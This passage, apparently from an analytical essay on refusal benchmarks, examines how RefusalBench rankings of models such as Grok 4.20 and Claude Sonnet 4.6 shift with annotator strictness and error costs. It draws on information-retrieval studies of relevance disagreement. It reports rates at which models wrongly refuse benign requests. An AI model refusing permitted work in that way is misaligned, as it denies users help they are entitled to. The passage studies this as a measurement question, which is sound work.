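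RefusalBench's main ranking can also reverse depending on how bad each kind of error is. Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.20 wrongly refused 29 fewer of every hundred benign requests but wrongly answered 18 more of every hundred dual-use ones. If a service receives equal numbers of each, Sonnet is the better model when a wrong answer is more than 1.6 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If it receives 1,000 benign requests for every dual-use one, a wrong answer would have to be about 1,600 times as bad. Neither ratio is extreme for biology, so a company can't use J alone to determine which model is better calibrated for its users.

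### Whether rankings survive a change of annotators

Researchers who build search engines have faced this problem since the 1950s. They test their systems by checking how many of the documents found are relevant, and people disagree about relevance. In one of the first tests, two organizations compared their systems on 98 requests. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) recounts that the groups agreed on only 31% of the relevant documents, even after reviewing each other's choices, and the test collapsed. Later researchers usually avoided the problem by having only one person judge the documents for each request.

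*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested whether disagreement about which documents are relevant changes how search systems rank. It used data from TREC, a series of search tests organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the first experiment, two additional people judged documents for each of 49 requests. The three sets of relevant documents overlapped by only 30% on average, yet the 33 search systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever judgments Voorhees used. A second experiment with 74 systems gave a similar result.

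Saracevic reviewed seven studies of this kind and concluded that disagreement between judges has little or no effect on how systems rank, as long as researchers average results over many requests. But he also found that pairs of systems sometimes swapped places, that results for individual requests varied a lot, and that the ranking changed when only highly relevant documents counted.

The finding still mostly holds for modern search systems. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues had eight researchers judge documents again for 43 requests from a popular 2019 test, in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025). The requests were short and open to interpretation. For "is cdg airport in main paris", one person accepted documents that only mentioned the airport was near Paris, while another wanted travel details. Agreement was low, but about 94% or 95% of pairs of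 systems stayed in the same order.

The systems that moved most used large language models or had learned from them. The best systems were also so close to the human judges that the test could no longer separate them. Parry and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned their systems, directly or indirectly, to one set of judges' opinions. Developers who repeatedly test their models on the same refusal benchmark could do the same.

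A more basic reason why stable rankings may not carry over to refusal is that models differ in leniency, just as annotators do. A lenient annotator in a refusal test therefore helps permissive models and hurts cautious ones, whereas a lenient judge in a search test accepts more documents, which tends to help all the systems.

Averaging may not remove this effect. In a search test, different people judge different requests, so strict and lenient judgments partly cancel out. If strict and lenient annotators each labeled about half of the borderline requests in the opening example, the accuracies of A and B would usually be within two percentage points of each other. When one annotator labels them all, or a whole team applies the same strict codebook, the gap is four points, and whether A or B scores higher depends on who did the labeling.

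Even a stable ranking might not be enough. Someone choosing between two search engines mainly needs to know which is better, but a company about to release a model also needs to know roughly what share of dangerous requests it will answer. For B, that share is 41% or 23% depending on the annotator, even if B's rank stays the same.

Test authors can check how much this matters by calculating the ranking more than once. RefusalBench has no competing annotators, but we can imagine a strict one who thinks models should refuse the whole borderline tier and a lenient one who thinks they should answer it. Weidener and colleagues' refusal rates then give these values of J:

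| Model | Borderline tier left out | Models should refuse it | Models should answer it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Grok comes first in every column, but its lead over Sonnet almost disappears under the strict labels. GPT-5.5 is well ahead of Opus 4.7 under the lenient labels but well behind it under the strict ones. Anyone who publishes a ranking should explain that the order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 depends on how the reader thinks a model should treat borderline requests.
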